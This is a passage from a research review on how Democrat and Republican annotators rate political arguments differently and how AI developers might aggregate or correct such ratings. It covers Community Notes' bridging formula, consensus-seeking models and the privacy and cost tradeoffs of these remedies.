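Researchers can also train one model to reproduce the spread of public opinion. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small Llama model on OpinionQA. On new questions, the average distance between its answers and the public's, where 0 is a perfect match, was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the original model. Making the original model less confident reduced the distance to 0.17, so roughly half of the improvement needed no new knowledge of public opinion. A version trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost some of its creative ability, which suggests this kind of training can have unexpected side effects.

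Both projects preserve differences in opinions on issues. Neither tested whether a model could reproduce the parties' ratings of an argument.

### Rewarding what both parties rate well

A developer could reward a response according to the lower of the two parties' ratings instead of their average. In the earlier four-argument example, the lower rating is 3.4 for both strong arguments and 2.7 for both weak ones. This rule ranks the arguments by quality, treats the two sides equally, and doesn't depend on how many Democrats are on the panel.

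But it can favour the arguments preferred by whichever party rates more harshly. If Republicans gave every argument half a point less, the strong left-wing argument would score 2.9 and the strong right-wing one would still score 3.4, so the right-wing argument would win only because Republicans were stricter.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) uses a similar idea to define neutrality. Its ideal answer has equal approval from both sides, and no other answer could raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The researchers compared several rules, including the lower-rating rule, for choosing among eight responses to each prompt. The rules mostly picked the same response. The researchers only evaluated existing answers and did not train a model to maximise the score.

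The largest working example of such a rule is Community Notes, the system on the social network X in which users write and rate notes that add context to posts. As *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains, a note appears publicly only if people with different viewpoints support it. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the formula used to predict person u's rating of note n:

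predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general level of ratings, and i_u is how generous the person is, which accounts for some people rating more harshly than others. The last term measures how well the person's viewpoint matches the note's. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness regardless of viewpoint. A note appears only if its i_n is at least 0.40.

Suppose raters on the left give one note an average of 0.7 and raters on the right give it 0, while both sides give a second note 0.5. If 80% of raters are on the left, the first note has the higher raw average, 0.56 against 0.50. Ignoring the general terms and the details of fitting, the formula gives the first note a helpfulness of only 0.35 and the second 0.50, so only the note that both sides like appears.

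Community Notes infers raters' viewpoints from patterns in their ratings, without asking for their party. *Birdwatch* (2022), which introduced the algorithm under the system's original name, reports a survey confirming that the algorithm chose notes that people of different political affiliations found helpful, and did so better than a method without the viewpoint term. Because the algorithm places everyone on a single line, it may miss disagreements that don't follow the main political divide.

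In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), raters on the left, on the right and in the centre each marked AI-written fact-checking notes as helpful more often than human-written ones. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes using such ratings to train the models that write the notes. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) describes a system that drafts several notes and selects the one most likely to appeal to a simulated jury of diverse raters. Real contributors found the selected notes more helpful than the best human-written ones.

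*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, 2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write statements on moral and political questions that a group of people could agree on. A reward model predicted each person's approval and ranked the candidate statements by their appeal to the group. People preferred these statements to the best human-written opinions more than 65% of the time. When the study secretly generated statements from only some members' opinions, the excluded members were more likely to dissent, so this kind of objective helps only the people whose opinions are included.

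A note adds facts to a post and a consensus statement is meant to express common ground, whereas an argument for stricter gun laws is supposed to take a side. Belief elicitation is the only method tested so far for which researchers compared Democrats' and Republicans' judgements of political arguments, and they asked participants only whether the texts were arguments.

### Error or legitimate difference

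Researchers disagree about whether partisan divergence is a fault. Jakobsen and colleagues call it bias and warn that it could make a model worse at recognising one party's arguments. Romberg and colleagues believe that an argument can have several valid ratings, and that averaging them or taking a majority vote can erase minority views. They accept that some disagreement is error, but do not offer a way to distinguish it from valid disagreement.

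Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, traces such disputes to different ideas of the annotators' role. On one view, annotators stand in for the developer, applying its judgement to cases it has no time to consider. On another, they provide evidence about a fact or about what the public thinks. On a third, they have authority to decide how the model behaves, as a representative sample of the public.

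If annotators stand in for the developer, partisan divergence is noise, and the developer can overrule answers it considers wrong. Coyne places InstructGPT here because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and favoured applicants who agreed with them. If annotators represent the public, removing their differences defeats the purpose of asking them. Coyne argues that a developer can't combine these approaches, so a company that selects annotators for agreeing with it can't claim that the public chose the model's values.

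The same annotators can have different roles for different questions, so the answer depends on which sense of argument quality the developer asked about.

When annotators rate an argument's logical quality, their opinions of its conclusion should be irrelevant, so removing the divergence those opinions cause makes the labels more accurate. If annotators disagree over a premise, such as whether waiting periods prevent deaths, looking for evidence is better than correcting the ratings statistically, because one side may be better informed.

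If an argument persuades Democrats but not Republicans, an accurate assessment of its rhetorical quality should reflect that gap. A developer should keep the two parties' ratings separate, for instance with a jury system, and use the ones that match the intended audience, because an average would not describe either party's response.

Dialectical quality depends partly on what the audience can accept. When the audience includes both parties, a rule that requires approval from both measures this almost directly. The rule can still be unfair to an argument that answers every objection well but reaches a conclusion one party will never accept.

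An instruction to "pick the better argument" doesn't specify whose standards annotators should apply. Coyne suspects that vague instructions lead some annotators to guess what the company wants, others to apply their own standards, and others to consider the public's. The resulting data mix all three approaches, and no later correction can recover which one each annotator used. Coyne recommends treating these as separate questions and designing the annotation differently for each, which would also require more labels.

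### What the remedies cost

Measuring or correcting partisan divergence usually requires sensitive personal data. Jakobsen and colleagues treated participants' party affiliation as sensitive, and Ferrara and colleagues recommend treating annotators' identifiers and estimated biases the same way. An estimate of how strongly someone favours arguments for gun control is nearly a record of that person's politics. One version of bias-adjusted DPO avoids this by estimating a single bias for the whole panel, and produced almost the same models. Community Notes doesn't ask contributors for their party, but the viewpoints it infers could reveal their affiliation.

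People's stated party isn't always reliable. Jakobsen and colleagues recruited Democrats and Republicans using a survey company's records, then excluded people who reported a different affiliation. They excluded 80 people from the first experiment and 22 from the second, about 6% each time. Some may have changed their affiliation since the company recorded it, and others may have answered carelessly. If 6% of each party's group really belonged to the other party, a true gap of 1.2 rating points would appear as about 1.06. The problem could get worse if a developer paid more for annotators from a hard-to-recruit party, because people would have a reason to misreport their affiliation.

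Representing both parties also takes more annotators. Resnick and colleagues paid annotators $1 per rating if they did research and $0.50 if they only read the article. At those rates, ratings from 18 liberals and 18 conservatives who do research cost $36 per article, compared with $1.50 for ratings from three people who only read it. Romberg and colleagues say there is no clear minimum number of annotators, since the number needed depends on whether the goal is to model groups or individuals.

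A model trained to win both parties' approval might learn to write bland answers that offend no one. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) studied four sets of statements from Pol.is, a platform where people vote on one another's proposals, and found that ambiguous statements were not significantly more likely to win support from both of the main opinion groups. This is somewhat reassuring, but the people who wrote the statements weren't being trained to maximise approval, and a model trained that way could discover vague wording that people seldom use.

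*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes a reward that rises as an answer's framing becomes more balanced but is zero if the answer is unhelpful, however balanced. An AI judge scores helpfulness to discourage shallow or hedging responses. Telling a model to be balanced may not be enough. In *Modular Pluralism*, instructions to reflect diverse views often produced rigid answers in the form "on one hand" and "on the other".

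Even a well-written balanced answer fails a user who asked for the strongest case for stricter gun laws. If annotators from both parties must approve of that case, the model may learn to weaken it. A test with paired prompts, like Anthropic's, may suit such requests better.
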